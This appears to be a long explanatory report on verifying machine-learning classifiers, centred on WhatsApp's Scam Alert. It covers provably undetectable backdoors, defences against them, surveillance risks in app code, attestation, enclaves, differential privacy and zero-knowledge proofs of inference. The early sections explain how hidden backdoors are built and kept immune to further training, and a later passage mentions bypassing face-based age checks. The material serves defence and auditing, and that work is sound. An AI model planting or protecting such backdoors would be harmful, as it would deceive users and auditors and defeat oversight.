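|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
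| Random features | Random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard for quantum computers |
| Obfuscated network | Any trained network that the developer then obfuscates | Weights | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. SHA-256 appears to be one. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a much stronger assumption, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

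### Applying the proofs to an ordinary classifier

These theorems prove that undetectable backdoors can exist under certain conditions. They are not evidence that any company has shipped one.

The signature construction works on any classifier, including a scam detector, but it hides the backdoor only from people who can't see the weights. Testers who have only a phone could send messages for decades without finding the backdoor, which is a strong reason to give researchers the weights.

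The white-box proof for random features does not carry over to ordinary neural networks. Most networks start with random weights, but training then changes all of them, which might destroy the arrangement around *s*. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor can survive training. Text classifiers are also harder to attack in practice, because there may be no message whose words produce exactly the numbers *x* + *s*.

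The obfuscation result applies only where obfuscation is normal. If a company published a model for inspection and its weights were obfuscated, researchers could reject the model for that reason alone.

For ordinary networks, nobody has proved whether white-box inspection can detect every backdoor. The theorems are consistent with the good detection results in TrojAI, where the attackers mostly used standard methods. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through altered training data would probably be detectable.

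The constructions help someone get particular inputs past a model. They are less useful for surveillance, because a person with the key has to alter each input, and a journalist's source would not do that. A publisher could instead store the hash of the source's name in the model, and have the model flag any message containing a name with that hash. Reading the weights wouldn't directly reveal the name, but names are much easier to guess than signatures. The server that classifies 10,000 messages a second could try a list of eight billion names in about nine days.

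### The lattice discoveries of 2026

The random-feature backdoor depends on the hardness of lattice problems, and several results in 2026 raised doubts about that hardness. The most important came from Anthropic on November 30. Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that two problems behind much of post-quantum cryptography could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, at least in theory.

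Those problems concern structured lattices, whose extra algebraic properties make encryption faster. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm exploits that structure. CLWE is as hard as problems on arbitrary lattices, which need not have that structure. A panel of cryptographers who saw the results before publication reported that Anthropic had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), other findings in the same release strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, counts three of the four papers as supporting lattice security.

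A more direct threat had appeared in the summer, when Daniel Simon claimed an efficient quantum algorithm for general lattice problems. If correct, it would have removed the basis for believing that CLWE is hard. Three other researchers refuted it on August 15. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that they proved the algorithm itself can't work, so the flaw can't be fixed with a better proof.

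Researchers have made some progress on solving unstructured lattice problems with ordinary computers. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for learning with errors, the older problem on which CLWE is modelled. For some settings, its running time grows as 2 to a power proportional to *n* / ln ln *n*, instead of *n*. The divisor grows slowly and is about 1.9 when *n* is 1,000. An algorithm like this might force an attacker to use a larger model, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which rules out only detectors whose running time grows as a fixed power of *n*.

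The random-feature proof therefore still holds. The weaknesses in elliptic curves that emerged in December don't protect testers against the signature backdoor either. They might make Ed25519 signatures forgeable, but an attacker could use a hash-based signature scheme instead.

### Judging one input at a time

A defender may not need to decide whether a model has a backdoor. It can be enough to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible, using a different game:

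1. The attacker chooses an honest model *f* and the kind of inputs it will receive.
2. The referee picks one input at random as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second model that gives a different answer for the trigger but disagrees with *f* on at most a fraction *ε* of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

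The choice in the second step must be random, because an attacker who could choose the trigger in advance could make the two cases look identical.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can draw a small sample of inputs, label them with the suspect model and use these labeled examples to predict the model's answer for the input in question. The sample has to be small so that it probably contains no corrupted labels. If the model's real answer differs from the prediction, the input may be the trigger. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

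How well this works depends on the VC dimension of the class of models, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. The best defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to the VC dimension multiplied by *ε*, so defense is harder when the models are more flexible or the backdoor affects more inputs. For a VC dimension of one million and a backdoor that affects one input in a billion, the product is 0.001.

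With realistic computing time, the defence works for any class of models that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. For decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions, the defence can take no longer than running the tree once if all inputs are equally likely. But Christiano and colleagues proved that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no efficient defence covers every program of reasonable size. Large neural networks can imitate such programs, so a general efficient defence for them is unlikely without further restrictions.

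### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe a defence that does not try to detect a backdoor. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. In their example, a tax authority buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns, unaware that the supplier has built in a secret list of people to audit or leave alone.

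The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 20 + 30 might have chosen one of the bad inputs. Instead of asking directly, the user picks a random number, say 47, and asks for

20 + 47 = 67

30 − 47 = 83 (since −17 becomes 83)

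67 + 83 = 50 (since 150 becomes 50)

All three answers are correct about 61% of the time. The user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common result. An attacker who corrupted only the answer to 20 + 30 would gain nothing, because the user never asks for it.

The same approach works for a model if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. When they are close to a linear function or a polynomial, the defender can calculate a clean answer for one input from the model's answers to other, random-looking inputs. For another class, which includes shallow decision trees, the defender can build an entire clean model. The defender doesn't need the weights. The method guarantees essentially the same result with or without a backdoor, though that result may still be wrong for a particular input.

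No comparable pattern is known for scams. No formula determines whether a message is fraudulent from the labels of a few unrelated messages, so the theory provides no ready method for cleaning Scam Alert's model.

The 2022 paper also examined a defence that adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. This blocks triggers that depend on small changes to the input. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change, or corrupt the answers for every input near the target. The 2024 method avoids the second attack because its queries are not close to the target.

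### Training that outsiders can repeat

Training the finished model a little further does not reliably remove the backdoor. Its signature check stays off for every ordinary input, so further training usually does not change it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) also showed how to protect a whole network from such training by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight then has no effect on the answer, so the gradients are zero and ordinary training does nothing. A researcher would notice, though, that such a model could not learn.

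Training a new model from scratch avoids any backdoor in the old weights. If an outside organisation trains a model with the publisher's data and code but its own random numbers, it can compare the two models' behaviour, but the weights will differ. To confirm the published weights, it has to repeat the original training exactly, with the same random choices. The hash of the result should match the one in the signed manifest.

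Publishing the random numbers themselves would not expose the random-feature backdoor, because the attacker's numbers look random. A publisher can instead disclose a short seed, such as a 256-bit number, from which a standard public generator produces all the others. In the stricter version that Collins and colleagues built, an honest list *g* meets the attacker's condition for a given key about once in 500 times. The probability that all 1,200 lists would meet it is about 1 in 2^10,759, so an attacker who could try every 256-bit seed would almost certainly find none that produced the backdoor.

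A dishonest publisher could still try many seeds and keep the model it liked best. To prevent this, several organisations can choose the seed together:

1. Each organisation picks a secret random number and publishes its hash.
2. After all the hashes are public, each reveals its number, and the others check it against the hash.
3. They combine the numbers into one seed.

If at least one organisation chooses its number honestly, the others can't steer the result, although the organisations need a rule for anyone who refuses to reveal a number. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest joint coin-tossing of this kind, or letting the verifier supply the randomness. They also propose that the trainer could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed procedure. The verifier then wouldn't have to repeat the work, but the trainer would need much more computing.

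Repeating the training of a phone-sized classifier should be affordable, but getting identical weights takes care because small rounding differences between processors can grow over thousands of training steps. The outside organisation would need to use the same software, fix the order of calculation, and repeat the quantisation to get the file that phones run.

For Scam Alert, the training data is a bigger obstacle, because publishing the reported conversations would expose private messages. An auditor could repeat the training on Meta's premises and publish only the hash of the resulting weights, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

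A matching hash would show that the weights came from that data and code, but the publisher could still have tampered with the data. If the publisher had labelled messages about a journalist as scams, repeating the training exactly would reproduce the same hidden function. But the auditor could search the training messages for the journalist's name and check their labels, which is much easier than finding the name's effect in the weights.

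## What the app does with the model's output

The app's ordinary program code determines which messages the model scores, how high a score must be for the app to act, and what the app then does, such as warning the user or sending a report. The weights determine only how the model turns text into a score, so that is all an auditor learns by repeating the model's training and reading every training message.

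### From a score to a warning

Scam Alert checks only messages from non-contacts, so it doesn't check most private conversations, but it also misses some scams that better weights can't catch. If a gang takes over a friend's account, the friend is still a contact, so the model never receives the request for money. A stranger who first persuades the victim to save the number might also avoid the check.

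Starks reports that the warning appears before the user can start typing. Malwarebytes' *WhatsApp is testing a new warning for scam messages* (2026) points out that hiding it from the sender should avoid alerting a scammer. But if a scammer convinces the victim that the warning is a mistake, the victim can turn off the protection for that chat with one tap, because Scam Alert never flags a chat again once the user marks it as trusted.

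After marking a chat as trusted, the user can also choose to send WhatsApp the last five messages received in it, to improve the model. Users mostly trust a chat when they think the warning was wrong, so many of these messages will be innocent and private. Meta doesn't mention asking the sender for permission. The option might also help scammers. Abelson and colleagues describe how spammers send spam to their own email accounts and click "not spam" to mislead the filter. A gang could similarly send scam messages to its own phones, trust the chats and share the messages as false alarms. Meta doesn't explain in its overview how it would filter these out.

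### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on the harm done by each kind of mistake. Suppose that a score *p* is the true probability that a message is a scam, that a needless warning does harm *w*, and that a missed scam does harm *m*. Warning the user is the better choice when the expected harm of silence is greater:

*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *w*

which gives

*p* > *w* / (*w* + *m*)

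If a missed scam is four times as bad as a needless warning, the app should warn at any score above 0.20. If the app reported people to the police instead, a false report might be 99 times as bad as a missed scam, and the threshold should be 0.99. The threshold of 0.90 in the earlier examples would suit a developer who thought a needless warning was nine times as bad as a missed scam. That seems too high for a single warning, although people who see many false alarms may start to ignore all warnings. Meta's overview gives no figure for Scam Alert.

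An app can also wait for several detections before it acts. Apple's 2021 plan for finding abuse images would have revealed nothing to Apple until an account had about 30 matches. Suppose an account holds 10,000 innocent photos and the software wrongly matches 1 in 1,000, a deliberately high error rate. The account will have 10 false matches on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of reaching 30 is about 1 in 4 million, but the chance of reaching 10 is 54%. Abelson and colleagues warned that governments could press Apple to lower the threshold. Lowering it would not change the hashing model or the list of images.

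### The same weights as a warning and as a reporting system

In simplified form, the code around a scam classifier might look like this:

```
if sender not in contacts and chat not trusted:
    if model(message) >= 0.90:
        show_warning(chat)
```

A programmer could turn it into a surveillance system by deleting the first line and changing the other two:

```
if model(message) >= 0.60:
    send_report(sender, message)
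```

The package-fee scam scores 0.93, which triggers both versions. Suppose a friend writes "Can you send me the $20 for lunch?", a message the model would give 0.65. The first version never scores it, because the friend is a contact, but the second sends it to the company without telling anyone.

The model's hash is the same in both cases, so Cloudflare's signature still verifies and the ledger needs no new entry. The results of every test that researchers have run on the weights also remain correct.

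The change has a large effect on privacy. Suppose each user receives 1,000 harmless messages a month, 20 of them from strangers. If 1% of harmless messages score at least 0.90, the first version shows each user a needless warning about once every five months. If 5% score at least 0.60, the second version reports 50 harmless messages per user per month, or 2.5 billion a month across 50 million users.

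These weights would still mostly pick out messages that resemble scams. To look for political leaflets, the publisher could train a new model, which would have to appear in the ledger, or put a list of words in the app. According to Abelson and colleagues, Europol, the EU's police agency, was already searching text in 2021 using a list of about 5,000 words for drugs and guns in several languages. A messaging app that decrypts a message can search it for words without any model, so users had to trust WhatsApp's code before Scam Alert existed, and they still do, even with the public ledger and the published weights.

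### What the activity log can confirm

Users can turn on the activity log under Account > Request Info > Scam Alert Activity. Meta says in one place that the log shows which messages the model scanned, and in another that it records the messages the model flagged. A list of all scanned messages would let users confirm that the app did not scan messages from their contacts. If the log holds only flagged messages, it would omit any message from a contact that the model scanned and gave a low score.

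Either way, the app writes the log, so a dishonest publisher that added the reporting code above could leave that code's activity out. The log is therefore more useful for finding mistakes than for catching deception.

### Reverse engineering the app

Researchers can find out what an app does by translating its compiled code into a more readable form and watching it run. In 2025, Martin Albrecht and Benjamin Dowling of King's College London and Daniel Jones of Royal Holloway did this with WhatsApp to study its encryption. *WhatsApp still vulnerable to security flaws discovered almost a decade ago* (King's College London, 2025) calls their work the first formal analysis based on reverse engineering the app.

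The researchers worked out WhatsApp's protocols, compared them with Meta's published description, and proved that anyone who could break the protocols could also solve several very difficult mathematical problems. This confirmed that WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end. They also confirmed that someone who controls WhatsApp's servers can add a stranger to a group chat, a weakness other researchers had reported in 2017. WhatsApp replied that it notifies group members when someone joins.

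The proof covers the protocols that protect messages between devices. An app could follow them, decrypt a message on the recipient's phone and then send a copy to someone else. The study also appeared more than a year before Scam Alert. To check Scam Alert, researchers would have to find where the app calls the model and trace the score through all the code that uses it. Meta invites researchers to examine the app's compiled code, but the early build it gave some of them was for Android, and Meta mentions no equivalent review of the iPhone version.

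Outsiders notice new features in WhatsApp's code. iMasters' *WhatsApp lança Scam Alert* (2026) reports that WABetaInfo had identified Scam Alert in Android test versions by June 2026, two months before Meta published the design. Deliberately hidden code is much harder to find. Abelson and colleagues retell a story about Robert Morris, a chief scientist at an NSA computer security centre, who was certain that the agency could find any backdoor in a program of under 10,000 lines. His team failed to find the backdoors that James Gosler of Sandia National Laboratories had hidden in fewer than 3,000 lines.

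A researcher who only watches the app's network traffic can also miss code that is present but switched off. Developers often ship a feature switched off and turn it on later from a server, sometimes for selected accounts. Everyone could then have the same app and model, while only one journalist's phone sent reports. A researcher reading the code might find the switch, but would not know which phones had it turned on.

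### Reproducible builds and Code Verify

An app is easier to read if its developer publishes the source code. Outsiders then need evidence that the app on their phones came from that source. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the source with the specified tools gets the same bytes as the developer, apart from the signature, and can compare them with the app on their phone. Signal, a rival messaging app, publishes its source and instructions for making this comparison on Android. WhatsApp keeps its source private, so outsiders can't make this check. The comparison is harder on iPhones because Apple encrypts the apps it distributes.

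WhatsApp offers a different check for its web version. A browser downloads the web app's code from WhatsApp's servers, which could send altered code to one person. Code Verify, a browser extension that Meta released in 2022, hashes the code the browser receives, compares the result with a hash that WhatsApp has given to Cloudflare, and alerts the user if the two hashes differ. This makes it harder to target one person with altered code, but it doesn't show what the code does, and it protects only people who install the extension. The extension doesn't check the Android and iPhone apps, where Scam Alert runs.

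Those apps normally come from Google's and Apple's stores, so Meta would probably need a store's help to send one person a special version. Google's public log of app packages would not expose that version, because the log covers only Google's own software.

| Method | What it can show | Can outsiders use it on WhatsApp's phone apps? | What happens after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | How one version handles messages and scores | Yes, with much effort | Researchers have to examine the changes |
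| Reproducible build | The app matches its published source | No | Anyone can compile the new source and compare |
| Code Verify | A browser has the code that WhatsApp registered | No | WhatsApp registers the new code, which then passes |

An update can add reporting code the day after researchers review the app and find none. Abelson and colleagues recount how French and Dutch police took over the update server of EncroChat, an encrypted messaging app popular with drug dealers, and used it to distribute an altered version that made messages easy to intercept. Refusing updates would protect users from such a change but leave them with old security flaws.

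### The argument that scanning will spread

Abelson and colleagues concluded in 2021 that nobody could safely deploy client-side scanning, however narrow its initial purpose. They argued that a scanner on a phone can potentially reach everything stored there, whereas a server can scan only what people upload. Only a policy decision would keep the phone scanner from looking for other material, and a software update would be enough to extend it from pictures to text, voice or video.

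They expected governments to ask for both. The EU had already raised terrorism and organised crime as further targets. The US clearing house for abuse images also looks for missing children, so they thought pressure to add face recognition would be unsurprising. They noted that the EU, the UK and Australia already had laws that let them order companies to redirect existing scanning tools.

Secrecy would make such changes hard to detect. A company might have to keep both the training data and the model secret, because publishing abuse images is usually illegal and attackers can sometimes extract training examples from a model. Outsiders then couldn't establish what the scanner detected. The group warned that if scanning became widespread, "the only protection would lie in the law".

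Their example is Green Dam, software that China required on new computers from 2009. The government presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. Programming errors let any website a user visited take control of the computer. Green Dam is good evidence that a filter can have a hidden purpose, but weaker evidence that an honest filter will gradually acquire one, because the political search terms may have been planned from the beginning.

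### Apple's safeguards

Apple had tried to meet this objection with technical limits. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) quotes Apple as saying that users should not have to trust it, or even a group of organisations colluding under one government. As Educated Guesswork explains, Apple would therefore discard any fingerprint submitted from only one country.

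For example, suppose an American organisation submitted the fingerprints A, B, C and D, and a British one submitted C, D and E. Apple's list could contain only C and D. Settings would show users the hash of their copy of the list, so that they could compare it with the published one. Researchers could inspect the phone's code to check that it calculated this hash correctly.

Under Apple's plan for an outside audit, quoted by 9to5Mac, each organisation would confirm which database it had sent, without giving the auditor the images or their raw fingerprints. Apple would then provide technical proof, in a secure environment on its own premises, that it had built the list from the shared entries alone. Apple would fail the audit if it had secretly added F, but would pass if both organisations had submitted a political photograph as C.

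Abelson and colleagues praised Apple for publishing the design in advance but thought the audit was poorly specified, partly because Apple had not named an auditor. They also warned that two governments could cooperate, and asked what Apple would do with a list from Russia and Belarus. Their main objection was that Apple might stop applying its own rules under pressure. It had already moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

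The safeguards would still have made some abuses harder to hide. Apple could not have added even one image to the list without changing the hash, and an audit could have exposed the addition. Trained classifiers can't be compared this simply, because nobody can pick out the entries that two sets of weights share.

### Is a private warning different?

Meta defends Scam Alert by pointing to the user's control over it and the limits on who learns the result. The user decides whether to turn it on, and the phone automatically sends only counts of warnings and responses. Nobody at Meta reviews a flagged message unless the user submits it, and a false alarm doesn't make the police suspect the sender.

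Abelson and colleagues included systems that only show the user a local notification, and stated that their analysis holds whoever receives the alert. But much of that analysis concerns software that searches people's devices against their interests and without their control, which doesn't describe Scam Alert. Their argument about secrecy is also weaker here because scam messages are legal to possess and Meta says it publishes the weights, although the training conversations remain private.

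The risk of a later change does carry over. An update could add reporting, and a government might find it easier to demand this from a company that already runs a classifier on millions of phones. But Meta would have to break several public promises at once, and researchers could look for the new code. Because the feature is optional, people could also turn it off, unless a law or an update removed that choice.

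Outside comment on the design has been mostly favourable. The security company Malwarebytes called Scam Alert a "promising example" of using AI on the device, noting that it is optional and does not report automatically. CyberInsider considered its privacy guarantees stronger than those of scanning on a server, but said they depend on whether researchers can verify Meta's implementation. This reservation is fair because most of the promises concern the app's code and only some concern the weights.

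### What the law requires of detectors

Abelson and colleagues also say that a proper audit of compulsory scanning would require giving knowledgeable outsiders who are willing to challenge the system access to the target images or training data. Where that material is illegal, the law would have to protect the auditors. Users would eventually have to be able to learn what the software had scanned and what the authorities had received.

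The EU has not settled its permanent rules on child sexual abuse material. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, and temporary rules that allow companies to scan other content run until April 3, 2028. If the exclusion survives, the regulation will not require scanning of encrypted chats in WhatsApp, and so will not create a reason to audit a detector in the app.

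At the start of December 2026, the main disputes were whether companies could search for new images and grooming as well as known images, and whether a judge should approve searches of specific users. Neither was about letting outsiders inspect the detection software. A judge could block a search of the wrong person and still not know whether the software also looked for something else.

The UK's plan goes further for images on children's devices. *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, September 2026) announced legislation to make it impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images. The block would be on by default and cover the camera and other companies' apps. Only adults who had verified their age could bypass it.

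*UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that child safety groups support the plan, while privacy experts warn about scanning. None of the three principles in the announcement requires an independent audit of the detector, a maximum error rate or public access to the weights.

An audit would matter more here than for an optional warning. No classifier catches every nude image, so a company trying to meet a standard of "impossible" would have to set a very low threshold. The filter would then block more harmless pictures, such as beach photos, and a child, unlike a Scam Alert user, could not override it. The government has not yet introduced the legislation and could still add an audit. It has also said it will reconsider the need for a law if companies act on their own, in which case Apple and Google would decide how much outsiders could check.

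## Proving which model ran

When WhatsApp checks a scam-detection model's hash before loading it, the check protects that phone at that moment. It leaves no record that an outsider could later use to establish which model scored a message, and an altered app could skip the check.

Users and auditors want proof of which model ran if they doubt the publisher's app. Suppose a journalist sees a warning on a message from a source and suspects that the app used something other than the logged model. The easiest check is to run the logged model again. Scam Alert's activity log shows which version flagged the message, so a researcher with that version's weights could run it on the same conversation and compare the results. The scores might differ slightly because processors round differently, a problem that *DiFR* (2025) addresses for large language models.

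A researcher can repeat the calculation only with both the weights and the input. A company that relies on a result from a user's phone often can't see the input, because the model runs on the phone to keep the input private.

### Face checks on Discord

In February 2026 the chat service Discord announced that it would apply teenage safety settings to accounts by default. It expected to confirm most users' age groups from what it already knew about them, according to Biometric Update's *Discord offers clarification on age assurance as users search for alternatives*. Others could show an identity document or record a short video of their face. According to Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ*, the software estimates age from the video entirely on the user's device. Discord and its suppliers never receive the video, and Discord learns only the age group.

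Running the age check on the user's device keeps images of their face private, but Discord can't see those images either. 404 Media's *Free Tool Says it Can Bypass Discord's Age Verification Check* reported on a tool whose creator said it could pass the check with a computer-generated man instead of the user. Children had earlier told the same outlet that they got past a check in the game Gorilla Tag with pictures of Donald Trump and a video game character. Both services used the same supplier, k-ID.

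In these cases the age model may have worked correctly on a false picture. A user who can alter the software might also skip the model and send "adult" directly. Discord would then receive the same answer that an honest adult's device sends.

In *Age Assurance Online*, Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026) distinguish two ways to supply a false face to face age estimation. In a presentation attack, the user holds a picture or mask in front of a real camera. In an injection attack, software replaces the camera's video with a different one. They rate face age estimation as vulnerable to presentation attacks and "very vulnerable" to injection attacks. Moving the model to a server would make the result harder to forge, but the server could still receive a false video, and honest users would have to send it video of their faces.

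### How attestation works

Attestation gives a distant party evidence about the software on a machine. It has three steps:

1. The processor hashes each part of the software as it loads and combines the hashes into one value, called the measurement.
2. It signs the measurement with a private key tied to the chip. The signed statement usually includes a random number from whoever asked for it, so that nobody can replay an old statement.
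3. The party that asked checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, then looks for the measurement in a list of accepted versions.

A common way to combine the hashes is to start from a fixed value *m*₀ and compute

*m*₁ = H(*m*₀, H(first program))

*m*₂ = H(*m*₁, H(second program))

and so on. Changing either program, or loading them in a different order, changes the final value. The measurement identifies the software but does not describe it. Connecting it with readable source code requires a reproducible build.

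### Scam Alert's counting system

In Scam Alert, the phone requests the attestation and Meta's server must supply it. To measure how well the model performs, Meta has phones count how often a warning appeared and how often users then trusted the chat or blocked and reported the sender. Each phone adds up these events over a period such as a day and sends only the totals, at a random time. The upload contains an approximate time and no device identifier.

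The counts go to an enclave, an isolated part of a server whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. Scam Alert's enclaves are confidential virtual machines, which the processor isolates from the people and programs that run the server. An upload proceeds as follows:

1. While idle, the phone fetches a list of counting jobs. It rejects any job whose privacy settings are too weak or that would exceed its daily limit on resources.
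2. Through a relay that hides its IP address, the phone connects to an enclave called the orchestrator, which returns an attestation.
3. The phone checks that the measurement appears in a log kept by a third party. If it doesn't, the phone sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts its counts for the orchestrator, which groups them with counts from other phones.
5. A second enclave, the aggregator, adds the counts to running totals and discards the individual uploads.

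The encrypted connection has to be tied to the attestation. Otherwise an attacker could pass on a real enclave's attestation while reading the phone's data on an ordinary computer. Scam Alert does this with RA-TLS, a protocol that includes the connection's key in the attestation the processor signs.

If Meta replaced the counting program with one that stored each phone's upload, the measurement would change. Phones would not send data unless the new program was in the log, where researchers could find it. But a log entry is only a hash, so the researchers also need the program itself. Meta said in August 2026 that it would publish the complete software image and the source code of the parts that affect privacy. Google has already published such code for a similar system, according to Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*.

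Meta says the phone checks the orchestrator's measurement but does not mention a direct check of the aggregator. The phone may therefore rely on the orchestrator's code to pass the phone's counts only to a genuine aggregator. Researchers could settle this by reading that code.

### Noise and minimum group sizes

Exact totals can reveal something about one person. If an attacker knows that 411 of a group's 412 warnings went to other people, the last one must have gone to the journalist. The aggregator therefore adds random noise before it releases a total. The standard for how much noise is enough is differential privacy, which requires that for any set of possible results,

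Pr(result with the person's data) ≤ e^*ε* × Pr(result without it) + *δ*

and the same with the two cases exchanged. If *ε* is 0.1, including the journalist's data makes any result at most about 11% more likely, apart from the very small allowance *δ*.

Suppose each phone may add at most 5 warnings to a daily total. A standard method, the Laplace mechanism, then adds or subtracts a random amount whose average size is 5 / *ε*, or 50 when *ε* is 0.1. An error of 50 hardly matters in a total of 100,000 warnings, but it would make a total of 60 useless.

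Privacy weakens with every release, because someone who sees many noisy totals can average out the noise. In the simplest accounting, the values of *ε* add up, so 30 daily releases at 0.1 give a total of 3. At that level, a result could be 20 times as likely with the journalist's data as without it. Meta limits the number and timing of releases to keep the total within a fixed budget.

The aggregator also suppresses any result that has too few contributors. If the minimum were 1,000 phones, Meta would get no results for an experimental model that only 600 phones had reported on.

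Meta's overview doesn't give the minimum group size or the values of *ε* and *δ*, so readers can't tell from it how strong the protection is. The app contains its own limits for all three, which researchers could read from its code. Meta also promised to show users the settings that applied to their data.

Attestation and noise protect the people who contribute counts, but they don't prevent false counts. A gang could run 10,000 altered copies of WhatsApp that falsely report that warnings were shown and that users trusted every chat. Even if the system accepted at most 5 events a day from each phone, the gang could add 50,000 a day. The enclave would add them up correctly, and Meta might conclude that the model was flagging too many harmless messages.

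### The chip maker and attacks on enclaves

Phones accept an attestation because a chip maker has certified the key that signed it. If somebody steals such a key, or the chip maker certifies a false one, an ordinary computer can falsely attest that it is running the approved program. The phone would find the right measurement in the log and send its data to that computer. Google Research therefore describes its system's guarantees as "subject to the correctness of" the enclaves in processors from AMD, Intel and others.

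The proof also depends on the signature scheme. Intel's attestation signatures use P-256, one of the elliptic curves that came under suspicion in December 2026, while AMD's use the larger P-384. Meta does not name the processors used for Scam Alert.

Researchers have attacked enclaves with software that runs on the same processor and infers secrets from timing or from traces in shared components. Others have attached equipment to a server's memory. Some of these attacks recovered the attestation keys. Chip makers have fixed many of the software flaws but generally don't promise protection against every physical attack, which is a weakness when the suspected adversary owns the building where the servers are.

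*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) cites attacks on SGX, an older Intel enclave design, as a reason not to rely on enclaves in encrypted messaging. Meta accepts that enclaves' guarantees "are not absolute" and adds other defences. Nobody can log in to the enclave remotely, changing its software takes several engineers, and the relay prevents an attacker from directing one user's data to a chosen machine.

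The last defence can be estimated. Suppose an attacker has broken into one of 200 servers and that each daily upload goes to a random one. The chance that the attacker receives at least one of the journalist's uploads within a year is

1 − (199/200)^365 ≈ 84%

The attacker would probably succeed, but would get only a few counts with no name attached. A broken enclave would do far more harm in a system that sent it whole messages.

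Cryptography can reduce the reliance on hardware. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes combining an enclave with a protocol that adds up encrypted contributions, where each phone sends a single message. An attacker who breaks only the enclave should then be unable to read any one phone's data.

### Attestation of the phone

A service such as Discord could request an attestation from the user's phone. Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity already let a company's server check that a request comes from a genuine copy of its app. On Android, the server can also check whether the phone appears unmodified.

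These services check the app but not any model it downloads later. A genuine app can check the model itself by refusing any whose hash is not in a signed manifest. The server then relies on the hardware to verify the operating system, the operating system to verify the app, and the app to verify the model.

Requiring trusted devices would make both injection attacks and forged answers harder, but it would exclude some honest users. Rescorla and colleagues note that protection against circumvention often depends on phones being closed systems, on which users can't freely change the software. Desktop computers are more open, and a service with this requirement could not offer face estimation on the web. People who have installed their own operating system on a phone might also fail the check.

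Phone attestation doesn't help a user who suspects the publisher. It would show that the journalist's copy of WhatsApp is the one Meta released, but that copy would contain any reporting code Meta had put into it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a particular model gave a particular output, so the verifier does not have to trust a chip. The prover keeps the input secret and, if necessary, the weights as well.

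Suppose a phone runs the simple word-based classifier from an earlier section, which starts from −0.9 and adds 1.6 for "fee", 1.0 for "release" and 0.9 for "package". The phone has to prove to a server that a message reached the warning threshold of 0.90, but must keep the message secret.

First, the publisher commits to the weights by publishing a value computed from them, much like a hash. Different weights used later would not match the commitment.

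Next, a developer turns the model into a circuit, which is a list of additions and multiplications. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer multiplies everything by 10:

*z* = −9 + 16*a* + 10*b* + 9*c*

Each of *a*, *b* and *c* is 1 if the message contains its word and 0 if it doesn't. The equation *a*(*a* − 1) = 0 ensures that *a* is either 0 or 1, and *b* and *c* have similar equations. A message with all three words gives *z* = 26.

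A threshold of 0.90 requires a *z* of about 22 on this scale. A circuit cannot directly test whether one number is larger than another, so the prover shows that *z* − 22 can be written with a few binary digits, which would be impossible if the difference were negative. Here the difference is 4, or 100 in binary.

Finally, the phone produces a proof that there are numbers that satisfy all the equations and fit the committed weights. The proof reveals to the server that the message reached the threshold, but not which words it contained.

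Many proof systems keep the proof short by encoding the whole calculation in polynomials and checking them at a random point. If the prover has cheated, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at most at *d* points. With a degree of 2^30 and 2^255 points to choose from, the chance of missing the difference is at most 2^30 / 2^255, or 1 in 2^225.

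### From a toy model to a neural network

A neural network needs many more equations, mostly for multiplying large tables of weights called matrices. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) proposes cutting each large matrix into smaller ones, proving each part separately and merging the proofs until one remains. For example, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights could become 16 matrices of 1,024 by 1,024.

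*NanoZK* (2026) describes a method that proves each layer of a language model separately. The prover runs the model once and commits to the numbers that pass from each layer to the next. Several computers can then prove different layers at the same time. The verifier checks every proof and confirms that the commitment to the weights belongs to the announced model. The proofs are about 6.9 KB per layer for networks up to 768 numbers wide, so 12 layers would need about 83 KB.

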